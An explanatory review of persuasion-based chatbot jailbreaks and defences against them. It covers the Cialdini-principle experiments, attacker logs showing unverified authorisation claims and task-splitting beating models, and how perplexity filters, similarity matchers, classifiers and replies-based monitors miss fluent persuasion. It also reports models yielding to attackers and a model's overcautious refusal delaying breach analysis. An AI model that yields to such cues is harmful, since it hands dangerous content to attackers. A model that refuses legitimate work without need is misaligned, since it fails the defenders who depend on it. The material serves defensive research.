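# Anomaly detection and self-correction as defences against persuasion-based jailbreaks in chatbots

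## What is a persuasion-based jailbreak, and why do chatbots give way to one?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word. To write an answer, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

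Developers train the network in stages. They first adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous quantity of human writing. It can then continue text fluently but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Next, they train it on instructions paired with good answers. People (or another model standing in for them) then compare the network's answers, and the developers adjust it towards the ones the raters prefer. The network learns to refuse in these later stages, when developers include requests for things like weapon designs or drug synthesis and reward it for declining.

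Refusal is a learned tendency of the same network that writes the helpful answers, not a separate safeguard. Because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random, it can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so researchers report how often each outcome occurs.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited content according to a specified judge, often another language model with a scoring guide. The method of counting attempts and the strictness of the judge can change the rate substantially.

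A persuasion-based jailbreak is written in fluent everyday language and uses social influence, such as claimed authority or earlier small commitments, to get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. The attacker needs neither a copy of the model nor computing power. Other jailbreaks are produced by machine optimisation. In GCG (2023), the best-known early method, an attacker with a copy of an open model uses its gradients to search for characters that, when added to a harmful request, make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string is gibberish to a human reader. Role-play and invented fictional scenes fall somewhere between the two types, since they are readable but rely more on unusual instructions than on social pressure.

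### Where a defence can sit

The model is only one part of a deployed chatbot, and the provider can intervene at several points:

- At the incoming message, a monitor can read the user's text before the model answers, and block or simplify it.
- In the model itself, the provider can train for resistance, add standing instructions, or read the network's internal activity while it works.
- At the draft reply, a checker can read the answer before the user does.
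- Across the whole conversation, a monitor can look for a direction of travel. This matters for a multi-turn attack, which spreads over several messages, each of which may look harmless alone.
- In the account history, the provider can look for patterns over days or weeks, such as a user who opens a new session after every refusal.

Anomaly detection scores how far a message or conversation departs from a model of normal behaviour and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A harm classifier instead learns from labelled examples to recognise prohibited content, whether or not the content is unusual. Both have a false positive rate, the share of harmless messages or conversations that they wrongly flag. In a self-correction loop, a critic checks the chatbot's draft answer, and the system rewrites or withholds the draft if the critic finds it unsafe. The critic may be a second model or another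 step of the same one. The hardest test for any of these defences is an adaptive attacker, who observes how the defended system responds and changes approach accordingly.

A persuasive message is harder to identify as abnormal than gibberish, because honest users also mention their jobs, thank the chatbot and complain about deadlines.

### A taxonomy of techniques, and the first large results

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws on decades of research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to classify 40 persuasion techniques under 13 broad strategies. The techniques range from logical appeal and expert endorsement, through compliments, emotional appeals and time pressure, to threats and misrepresentation. Two of them come up repeatedly in later work. Foot-in-the-door means getting a small request granted before making a larger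 one, and door-in-the-face means making a large request, expecting a refusal, and then making a smaller one.

Zeng and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite plain harmful requests using each persuasion technique. They first tested GPT-3.5 with 42 requests from 14 categories of prohibited use, producing 20 versions of each request for every technique, or 33,600 messages in all. GPT-3.5 effectively blocked the plain requests but gave way to many of the rewritten ones. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the strongest techniques, with success above 60% in some categories, while threats generally did poorly. The ranking changed with the subject. Logical appeal worked well for obtaining unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better. The researchers concluded that blocking a few techniques would not be enough.

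Their best-known figure comes from a second test, on 50 harmful requests and five models. For each request, they went through all 40 techniques up to ten times, using a fresh session for each attempt and stopping at the first success. They obtained the prohibited content for 92% of the requests on Llama-2 7b Chat, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. The scoring was strict in that only responses rated at the top of a five-point harmfulness scale counted as successes. But a request counted as jailbroken if any one of up to 400 messages worked, so 92% is far higher than the chance that a given persuasive message succeeds.

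In a three-round comparison, persuasion succeeded on 68% of requests with Llama-2, 86% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4, against 16%, 86% and 0% for GCG. Persuasion got 0% on two early Claude models from Anthropic. The paper also suggests that more capable models may be more open to persuasion because they understand it better, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 after three rounds is a single request out of 50. All five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They show that fluent persuasion could beat the technical attacks of the time on models whose developers had perhaps prepared for that kind of attack.

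### The Wharton experiments

The taxonomy work shows that persuasive rewriting can succeed if someone tries often enough. It is less useful for measuring the effect of the social cue itself, because a rewritten request differs from the plain one in many ways. A group centred on the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania designed an experiment to measure that effect and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026. The group includes Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose seven principles of influence the study uses.

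Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate deliberation before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help synthesising a regulated substance. The researchers took candidates from the US federal drug schedules and the government's list of precursor chemicals, grouped them by pharmacological type and ran a pilot on each. From each group, they then drew one substance for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The six targets were a steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor. Selecting substances this way makes the experiment sensitive to small effects of persuasion, but it also means that the baseline compliance rate does not estimate how often these models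 help with drug synthesis in general.

For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that lacked the cue. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, for a total of 126,000. Newer models often hedge, so the scoring had three levels: refusal, partial compliance (the answer names reagents but withholds key quantities or temperatures) and full compliance (the answer gives a substantive route with specifics). A language model did the scoring, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked a random sample of 70 conversations (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

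Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones, an increase of 16 percentage points, or an odds ratio of about 1.9. Dolan describes these as rates of complying "in some capacity", so they include partial answers, and 51.3% is not the share of conversations that ended in a usable recipe.

| Principle | What the cue appeals to | Control | With the cue | Difference (points) |
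|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | consistency with an earlier, smaller yes | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | what other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | the standing of an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | a favour already done | 24% | 31% | 7 |

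Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Increases in single cases can be much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own magazine, reports that the unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%.

The same models faced the same six substances throughout, yet compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, so the neutral framing of a request matters at least as much as most of the cues. In the researchers' example for commitment, the control is just the bare question. Models complied with the commitment control in 47% of conversations, more often than with the persuasive versions for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The experiment shows that adding a social cue to a given framing raises compliance, but whether a persuasive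 message works better than plainly asking depends on the framing around the cue. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect varied with how they worded the principle.

During testing, the models sometimes named the tactic. In one reasoning trace from the liking condition, the model noted that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance dropped sharply when a model detected a persuasion attempt, and that they had to make their cues subtler for the newer models. The prompts behind the 16-point figure had therefore already been adjusted somewhat to the models under test, and cruder ones would presumably have done worse.

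The group's earlier pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model without a reasoning step. Half of the requests were for the model to insult the user, and half were for instructions on synthesising lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The difference between this gain of 39 points and the later study's 16 does not show that models became less persuadable in a year, because the model, requests, prompts and scoring all changed between the studies. The pilot scored compliance as a plain yes or no, and only the later study picked substances for their middling refusal rates.

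The 2026 write-up attributes the smaller effect partly to the pilot's easier request, the insult. That can't be the full explanation, because persuasion raised compliance by almost the same amount for both of the pilot's requests, from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug. However, lidocaine is a mild target compared with an opioid, and the pilot's baselines varied widely. Depending on which control prompt introduced the request, GPT-4o mini explained the synthesis in 0.7% to 99.9% of conversations. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, in 70,000 further conversations, the average effect shrank to 28 percentage points. In a small follow-up on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations, and in the rest the model was already close to always complying or always refusing. The researchers now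 call the pilot preliminary. They think reasoning models resist persuasion better, and they may be right, but the two studies don't establish how large the improvement is.

A more recent test suggests that the direction of the effect can vary between models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) made a large request of nine production models from three providers and, after they refused, asked for a smaller version of it. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. The same technique reduced compliance by 15.5 to 23.0 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and the leading OpenAI and Google models. Haiku 4.5 is one of the three models that the Wharton group had found persuadable, so one kind of social pressure can make a model more compliant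 while another makes it less so.

Jordan also found that the technique did not carry over to refusals taken from public benchmarks, and that the content of a request mattered more than the technique. Of 265 refused requests for usable instructions, 263 were no longer refused when changed to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Many of those answers may not be jailbreaks by the definition used here, since models are often free to give an explanation. But the result shows that much of a measured "success" can come from a change in what the user is asking for, which is one reason matched controls matter so much in this field.

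### What attackers' own logs show

Experiments with prompts written by psychologists do not establish whether real offenders use persuasion tactics. Zeng and colleagues thought that persuasion is hard for untrained people and that the risk of widespread attack was relatively low, but the Wharton group thought that the tactics are universally known and need no expertise.

The best evidence on this point is an analysis of attackers' prompt logs that Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the researchers found the logs after lapses in the attackers' security. The logs came mostly from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* describes operations ranging from credential theft to bulk mail and fraud, run by people whose skill varied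 widely.

Most of the time, users only had to claim, without proof, that they owned the equipment, had permission for the work, or were taking part in a security competition. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some actors stored a claim of authorisation in the tool's memory, so that it applied to every later session. Others avoided having to argue by splitting the work into pieces that each looked innocent.

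Models pushed back in several cases. Some asked for written proof of authorisation, and one kept objecting to an operator of denial-of-service attacks, but only after delivering the basic tool. Another actor spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. In one bulk-mail operation, the model raised sound objections about consent, then gave way when the user made a single unsupported claim about where the addresses came from. It also supplied a justification that the user had not offered.

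Cisco Talos presents case studies and does not report how many requests the models refused. Attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed may not be typical, and most of the activity involved agents that run commands and write code rather than consumer chatbots. Still, the logs show that plain assertion works on commercial models often enough for criminals to rely on it, which supports the Wharton group's view over the earlier one on that question.

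Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they must also serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Refusing more requests also causes harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* cites the July 2026 breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, when the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.

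### Why social cues move a model

Nobody has established why chatbots give way to persuasion, but Meincke and colleagues offer a conjecture. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours, stick to what they have agreed to and go easier on members of their own group. A network that learns to predict such writing would learn that these cues tend to come before agreement. Training on human approval could then strengthen this tendency to agree, because raters reward answers that seem polite and cooperative.

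The half about training text is widely shared, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy built for detecting jailbreaks, presents it almost as fact. There is little direct evidence for it. Zeng and colleagues point out that the word "persuasion" appears over 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text used for training, but a word count is weak evidence that a network learned the pattern. Meincke and Shapiro offered better evidence when they told Dolan that citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. One would expect that result if the cue works by imitation of human writing, though they gave no figures.

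A model's fluency in the language seems to matter too. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive jailbreaks on open models in several Indian languages and found that they succeeded more often in languages the models handle well, such as English and Hindi. The paper attributes many of the lower rates in other languages to the models' poor command of them, with no sign of better safety training. This fits the imitation account, but it would also fit almost any attack that depends on the model understanding the message.

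Developers presumably train on broadly similar human text, so the text alone can't explain why models differ so much. Jordan saw one technique help on some model families and backfire on others. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) likewise found that models vary in which of Cialdini's principles work on them. The most likely explanation is the later stages of training. Zeng and colleagues guessed that this was true of the early Claude models, whose developer had replaced some human ratings with feedback from an AI, but they did not test it. If they were right, developers can change how susceptible a model is, at least to the cues they think to train against.

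The Wharton group also infers that the weakness lies beneath explicit reasoning, since persuasion still worked with reasoning enabled. Their design cannot settle this because all three models ran with reasoning enabled, with no matching run without it. Compliance fell when a model identified the tactic, which suggests that reasoning does sometimes help a model resist persuasion.

Some of what the Talos logs contain also has a less psychological explanation. A claim to own a server, unlike a compliment, bears on whether the request is acceptable, because the model ought to help if the claim is true. A chatbot that ignored everything users said about themselves would be useless to the security researchers Biasini has in mind, but one that takes such statements into account cannot check them from the text alone. Training a model to resist flattery would not help here, because an honest user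 and a liar can type the same sentence.

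## Can a persuasive jailbreak be recognised from the user's message alone?

Screening messages before the chatbot answers them is attractive because it requires no access to the model's internals. There are three main ways to do it. An anomaly detector measures how unusual the text is, and a similarity matcher compares it with known attacks. A classifier checks for signs of manipulation, based on either labelled training examples or a written description of those signs.

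### Perplexity filtering

The best-known anomaly detector for text uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. A scoring model reads the message token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and computes the probability of each token given everything before it. For a message of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

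Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the geometric average of the token probabilities is 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if each token were a choice among five equally likely ones. An average of 0.001 gives a perplexity of 1,000. The filter flags any message that scores above a chosen threshold.

Gibberish attacks such as GCG score very high on perplexity because a scoring model finds most of their tokens very improbable. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of attacks and defences, describes the original filter, by Alon and Kamfonas, as using a separate model to score incoming messages. Ordinary text around the gibberish can lower the overall score. A message with 80 tokens at probability 0.2 and 20 at 0.001 has a perplexity of only about 14, so a filter may need to score short stretches separately.

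A persuasive message has no such stretch. Zeng and colleagues generated theirs with a language model that chose the most probable word at every step, which almost guarantees a low perplexity score, so they left perplexity filters out of their defence tests. Their reasoning is convincing, but they did not measure how many persuasive messages such a filter would catch. Hong and colleagues tested what they call a perplexity filter, but it scores the chatbot's replies, so their results don't provide that measurement either.

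Lowering the filter's threshold would probably make things worse. Messages that contain typos, mix two languages or include a pasted error log are less predictable than a polished argument written by a language model, so a threshold low enough to catch the attacker would also flag many of them.

### Matching against known attacks

*Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs* (Pingua, Murmu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similarity matcher called Prompt-G. Its embedding model converts a text into a list of 768 numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Prompt-G compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. One database holds vectors for 666 known jailbreak prompts, and another for 390 harmful questions.

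Prompt-G checks the user's question separately from the instructions that set up the chatbot's role. If both resemble stored entries, the filter replaces the instructions with safe ones and removes the randomness from the model's choice of words. If only the question matches, it changes nothing and relies on the model to refuse.

This is a serious gap because a persuasive message usually contains no stock instructions for the filter to match. So even when the filter detects a harmful topic, it passes the message to the model whose refusal the persuasion is meant to overcome. Prompt-G also checks the reply for toxic language, but a politely written drug recipe may contain none.

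In the reported test, Prompt-G recognised 188 of 190 harmful questions and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. Pingua and colleagues report this as an "attack success rate" of 2.08% and compare it with success rates for other defences. But that figure is the 5 errors divided by all 240 questions, so it counts the three false alarms as successful attacks. Pingua and colleagues also say the test questions came from the same published collection as the database, and they describe no step to keep the two sets apart, so the filter may have been matching questions already in its database.

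Embeddings tolerate some rewording because they represent meaning as well as vocabulary. However, a persuasive message contains more than the request, such as a job, a reason or a story, and this extra meaning can make its vector less similar to that of the bare question stored in the database. The wording is also often new. Well-known role-play prompts circulate in nearly identical copies, but the model that Zeng and colleagues trained writes a new message for each combination of request and technique. Pingua and colleagues acknowledge that their filter depends heavily on the variety of attacks in its database, and they did not test it on persuasion.

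### Classifiers that know the tactics

A detector that could recognise persuasion in general would not need to have seen the particular message before. *Guarding the Guardrails*, published in October 2025, presents a taxonomy intended to help with this. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, of which 185 were successful jailbreaks.

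The researchers labelled the conversations by hand using seven families of technique:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation, such as claiming administrator rights
- persuasion
- cognitive overload
- encoding and obfuscation
- conflicting goals
- data poisoning, which here means planting misleading material in the conversation

Persuasion appeared in 250 conversations, 14.4% of which succeeded, compared with 6.4% of conversations that used no technique. Many conversations had several labels, so the 14.4% does not measure the effect of persuasion alone.

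The dataset was too small to train a detector, so the researchers instead tested GPT-5 on 91 successful attacks, with and without the taxonomy in its instructions. GPT-5 saw only the user's side of each conversation and had to name a technique or answer "benign". It detected 60 of the attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. Adding the taxonomy led to 13 new detections and 2 new misses, and GPT-5 missed 18 attacks either way.

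A split of 13 to 2 is unlikely to be luck, but the test included no harmless conversations. A detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%, and a long list of attack techniques might make GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. *Guarding the Guardrails* treats wrongly blocking harmless prompts as the less severe error. That is hard to accept for a public chatbot without knowing the false positive rate, because most messages are presumably harmless. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using the same conversations, which probably helped it to fit them.

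GPT-5 did much worse when it had to identify the techniques that had worked. It found 22% of the correct families on average without the taxonomy and 26% with it, even though it could now also read most of the chatbot's replies. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two tasks differ. Still, GPT-5 could often tell that something was wrong without recognising how the attack worked. It may have been reacting mainly to the harmful subject.

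A harm classifier checks a prompt's subject directly, but persuasion and storytelling can hide the subject too. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a trained safety classifier that reads each prompt on its own. The prompts it missed included harmful requests inside elaborate fiction, where the story's length and sophistication seem to make the harm harder to detect. It also missed requests for persuasive misinformation that looked like ordinary writing tasks, and prompts that were harmful only in the context of an earlier conversation.

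### The defence experiments of Zeng and colleagues

A screen that can't reliably detect persuasion might still be able to remove it. Zeng and colleagues compared detection with removal on the persuasive messages from their 50-request test, leaving out the Claude models because persuasion had already failed on them. The messages came from the test without defences, so the results don't show how well either defence would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

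The researchers first tried seven existing defences. Two changed the message before the model saw it: one paraphrased it, and the other broke its words into unusual fragments ("retokenising"). The other five tried to detect an attack. Four made random edits to the message and looked for changes in the model's response, and the fifth, RAIN, had the model examine its own behaviour. The researchers then designed three defences against persuasion. One was a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described the model as not easily persuaded and able to tell right from wrong. The other two were summarisers that reduced each message to its core request before passing it to the model.

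The table shows the share of requests for which persuasion still obtained the prohibited content, with the same repeated attempts as in the original test. The last column gives GPT-4's score out of ten on MT-bench, a test of general usefulness, where the researchers reported one.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
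| Retokenise | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| RAIN | 60% | 70% | 88% | – |
| Random dropping | 82% | 84% | 80% | – |
| Random insertion | 92% | 88% | 86% | – |
| Random swapping | 92% | 76% | 80% | – |
| Random patching | 92% | 86% | 84% | – |
| Anti-persuasion system prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Basic summariser | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Rewriting did better than detection overall. Random edits can break a gibberish string that depends on exact characters, but an argument still makes sense with a few words missing. Even with the best existing defence, persuasion still worked on 60% of requests with GPT-4. The strongest rival attack worked on 54% with no defence on the same model.

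Zeng and colleagues conclude that defences help less on more advanced models. Their figures support this for paraphrasing, retokenising and RAIN, but not for the random edits. Three of the four random edits helped the GPT models a little and did nothing for Llama-2. The researchers suspect the GPT models were better at understanding altered text. If so, some of Llama-2's apparent protection came from misunderstanding the altered text, which would affect honest users as well.

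The tuned summariser was by far the most effective defence. The researchers trained it on pairs of persuasive messages and the plain requests behind them, adding harmless examples so that it would not treat every message as harmful. It strips out the persuasion, so the model receives a plain harmful request of the kind it can already refuse, and the summariser does not need to recognise persuasion as an attack. But the training pairs came from the researchers' own earlier persuasive messages, so the 2% was measured on a familiar style of attack.

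It also lowered usefulness by more than two points, compared with about a tenth of a point for the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues recommend the system prompt for GPT-3.5 on these grounds, although the usefulness scores in their results table are for GPT-4. Both defences also worked against other attacks. For instance, the system prompt cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%.

### Later tests on newer models

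Persuasive rewriting seems to have become much less effective since those experiments. Hong and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The plain requests got harmful answers 10.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for persuasive rewrites based on the taxonomy of Zeng and colleagues. Rewriting changed 1.5% of answers from safe to harmful and 5.7% from harmful to safe. On five small open models, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 36.0% to 14.0%.

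Persuasion may still work despite this result, because the test used only one rewrite per request, written by the fairly weak GPT-4o mini, while the older experiment allowed up to 400 attempts. The choice of model to write the prompts can matter a great deal. When Hong and colleagues varied it for a different attack, the success rate on one target ranged from 27% to 61%. The Wharton group adjusted their wording to suit newer models and still found a 16-point effect. A generic persuasive rewrite probably achieves little in one attempt on current hosted models, but a carefully tailored one can still work.

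The same study retested some of the defensive ideas, including SmoothLLM, the source of three of the random-edit detectors in the table above. On the hosted models, SmoothLLM reduced average attack success only from 26.5% to 22.8%, and in 6.7% of cases it turned a safe answer into a harmful one. The study's averages cover many kinds of attack, most of which don't use persuasion.

Backtranslation resembles the summariser, and infers a plain version of the request from the model's reply. It reduced attack success from 26.5% to 4.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 10.7%, which makes it unusable, at least in the configuration tested.

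Adding a protective instruction can also make attacks more successful. RPO, which attaches safety text found by machine optimisation, raised average attack success on the open models from 37.9% to 41.2% according to the main judge, though two other judges found a small improvement or no clear effect. Against persuasive rewriting, it raised success by at least 14.6 points. RPO's text is very different from the plain sentence Zeng and colleagues used, so this doesn't refute their result, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that sentence without first testing whether it still works.

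The study's simple input filter reduced attack success on the hosted models from 26.6% to 9.9%, but it also ruined performance on harmless tasks. This is because, by default, it deletes any message that does *not* contain one of a list of phrases typical of refusals. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether sensible input screening works.

PrimeGuard, which assesses the intent and risk of a request and uses them to decide how to handle it, did much better. On the five open models, it cut average attack success from 37.9% to 6.9%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.0 points, and scores on tests of following detailed instructions fell by 10 to 12 points. This is the best evidence here for screening requests by what the user wants, although the models were small and only one of the 20 attacks was the persuasive rewrite.

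### Honest users give reasons too

Zeng and colleagues class 31 of the 40 techniques in the persuasion taxonomy as ethical, including logical appeal, citing evidence and telling a story. A classifier that flagged these techniques would flag people for explaining their requests, such as a nurse who mentions the ward she works on, a student who says what an essay is for and when it is due, or a novelist who describes a scene. People give these details partly because a chatbot gives better answers when the message states the purpose.

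Attackers use the same kind of explanation. In the Sapienza exercise, presenting a request as something low-risk, such as academic research, was the only technique that featured in at least one success on each of the nine tasks. *Guarding the Guardrails* classifies this as impersonation and fiction, but a real researcher would describe their work in much the same way.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that aggressively tuned jailbreak detectors flag harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history or a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. The first error should be easy to fix, because a better classifier would recognise that the crimes are fictional. The shopkeeper's question is harder to classify because a thief would want the same answer.

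Even professional labellers can disagree about such messages. *GLiGuard* reports that a substantial portion of its classifier's apparent misses involve debatable labels, where "safe" was a reasonable verdict or even a better one than the official label. Some of the apparent false alarms were also debatable. Measured error rates for these detectors are therefore less certain than they look, particularly for borderline messages.

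None of the defence tests above shows how a screen would treat an honest professional who gives reasons for a request. Prompt-G's test had only 50 harmless questions, and the GPT-5 detector's had none. The usefulness benchmarks cover general tasks, so they could easily miss mistaken refusals of such requests. A summariser that strips out persuasive framing would reduce the shopkeeper's question to a request for shoplifting methods, which the model might then refuse.

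How much this matters depends on the request. No job or deadline makes it acceptable for a public chatbot to explain how to build a nerve agent, so a screen can ignore the persuasion and judge the bare request. The summariser and PrimeGuard are promising for such cases. But the user's purpose does affect what the chatbot should say about overdose thresholds or common frauds. A screen that removes the stated purpose penalises honest users, so the provider has to decide how much to tell someone whose purpose it cannot check.

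## Can a monitor tell from the reply, or from inside the model, that something has gone wrong?

A monitor can also wait until the model starts to respond, then score how far the model's behaviour departs from its usual behaviour on harmless messages.

The provider can choose the threshold from harmless messages alone, by deciding how many false alarms to accept. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) sets its threshold so that the system refuses no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions. *SALLIE* (2026) applies a stricter limit of 0.1% to a detector that reads the model's internal states. A limit that low takes a lot of data to check. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

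### Disagreement between replies to altered copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, start from the idea that attacks are more fragile than ordinary messages. A jailbreak built on an elaborate template, or tuned by a long search, may stop working when a few characters change, while a question about red wine remains a question about red wine. JailGuard tests for this fragility in five steps:

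1. It makes eight altered copies of the message. Some have extra punctuation, some have masking symbols inserted (mostly in the sentences with the most repeated words), and some go through another language and back.
2. It sends each copy to the model and converts each reply into a vector.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of replies, which gives a table with eight rows and eight columns. It then divides each row by its sum, so that row i becomes a distribution Qᵢ showing how similar reply i is to each of the eight.
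4. It compares every pair of rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) = Σₓ Qᵢ(x) log(Qᵢ(x)/Qⱼ(x)), which is zero when the two rows are the same.
5. It flags the message if any of these values reaches 0.02. It also flags the message if all eight replies are refusals.

If seven of the replies are identical and the eighth is a refusal with a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the largest divergence is about 0.13 (using natural logarithms), well above the threshold. If the eighth is instead a differently worded answer with a similarity of 0.8, the largest divergence is about 0.01 and the message passes. One odd reply out of eight is enough to flag the message, whereas SmoothLLM, which also edits the message at random, follows the majority of replies.

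Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 attacks of 12 types and 6,000 harmless questions. It caught 86.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the harmless questions. These figures probably overstate JailGuard's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data and then reported results on all of it. Half of the attacks were hijacking attempts rather than jailbreaks. Hijacking inserts an instruction into material that the model is processing, for example to make a spam filter approve a message.

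None of the 12 attack types came from the persuasion taxonomy of Zeng and colleagues. The closest were PAIR and TAP, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent prose until another model complies. The attacks that JailGuard missed with every alteration were mainly milder requests near the boundary of what the model refuses. One was a TAP prompt that framed a smuggling-related question as a request for help with a story. The model treated such requests as harmless and answered every copy in much the same way, so there was no disagreement to detect.

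Persuasive messages may well behave like this. Random edits hardly weakened the ones that Zeng and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But paraphrasing weakened them more, and JailGuard's method of translating a message into another language and back works much like paraphrasing, so it might catch some of them.

It would also catch unreliable attacks by chance. If the model answers a message half the time, eight attempts will produce a mixture of answers and refusals in more than 99% of cases, even if the alterations have no effect. If the model answers 95% of the time, all eight replies will be answers in about two cases out of three. So the more reliably a persuasive message works, the less likely this method is to detect it. A borderline question from an honest user can also produce just as mixed a set of replies.

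Harmless questions with many possible answers also cause false alarms. A request to suggest names for a chat group will produce a different list every time. Even a factual question can produce varied replies. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two correct but differently phrased answers to a question about which pole Antarctica is at had a divergence of 0.11. Making more copies helps catch attacks, but it also gives harmless messages more chances to produce an odd reply. In a smaller test, the share of attacks caught rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, while overall accuracy for most types of alteration peaked between six and 14 copies.

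### Distance from normal activations

As a model reads a message, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer uses. A provider with access to the activations can record them for many harmless messages and measure how much a new message's activations differ from the usual pattern.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If f(x) is the vector of activations for message x, and the baseline messages have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then:

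d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and which activations tend to rise and fall together. If two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, a message that puts both at 2 above their means has a distance of about 2.1. A message that puts one at 2 above and the other at 2 below is equally far from the mean in a straight line, but its distance is about 8.9 because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

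The method needs no examples of attacks, but the choice of baseline determines what counts as abnormal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses a trusted set of training examples as its baseline and computes a separate distance in each layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) compares jailbreaks with legitimate prompts, which include both harmless and plainly harmful requests, so its detector looks for signs that someone has doctored the request. It treats a blunt request for a drug recipe as normal and leaves the model to refuse it.

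*Revisiting JBShield* finds a clear separation between legitimate prompts and its own variant of GCG, and reports that the detector also works well on other types of jailbreak. But GCG's gibberish is likely to produce unusual activations, while there is much less reason to expect a fluent persuasive message to fall far from the baseline.

Instead of measuring a general distance, a monitor can use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It responds only to the differences that separated its training examples, so a strange but harmless message won't necessarily trigger it, but it may also miss an unfamiliar kind of attack. The model already computes the activations, so a probe adds little computation, which makes it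 attractive for a live service.
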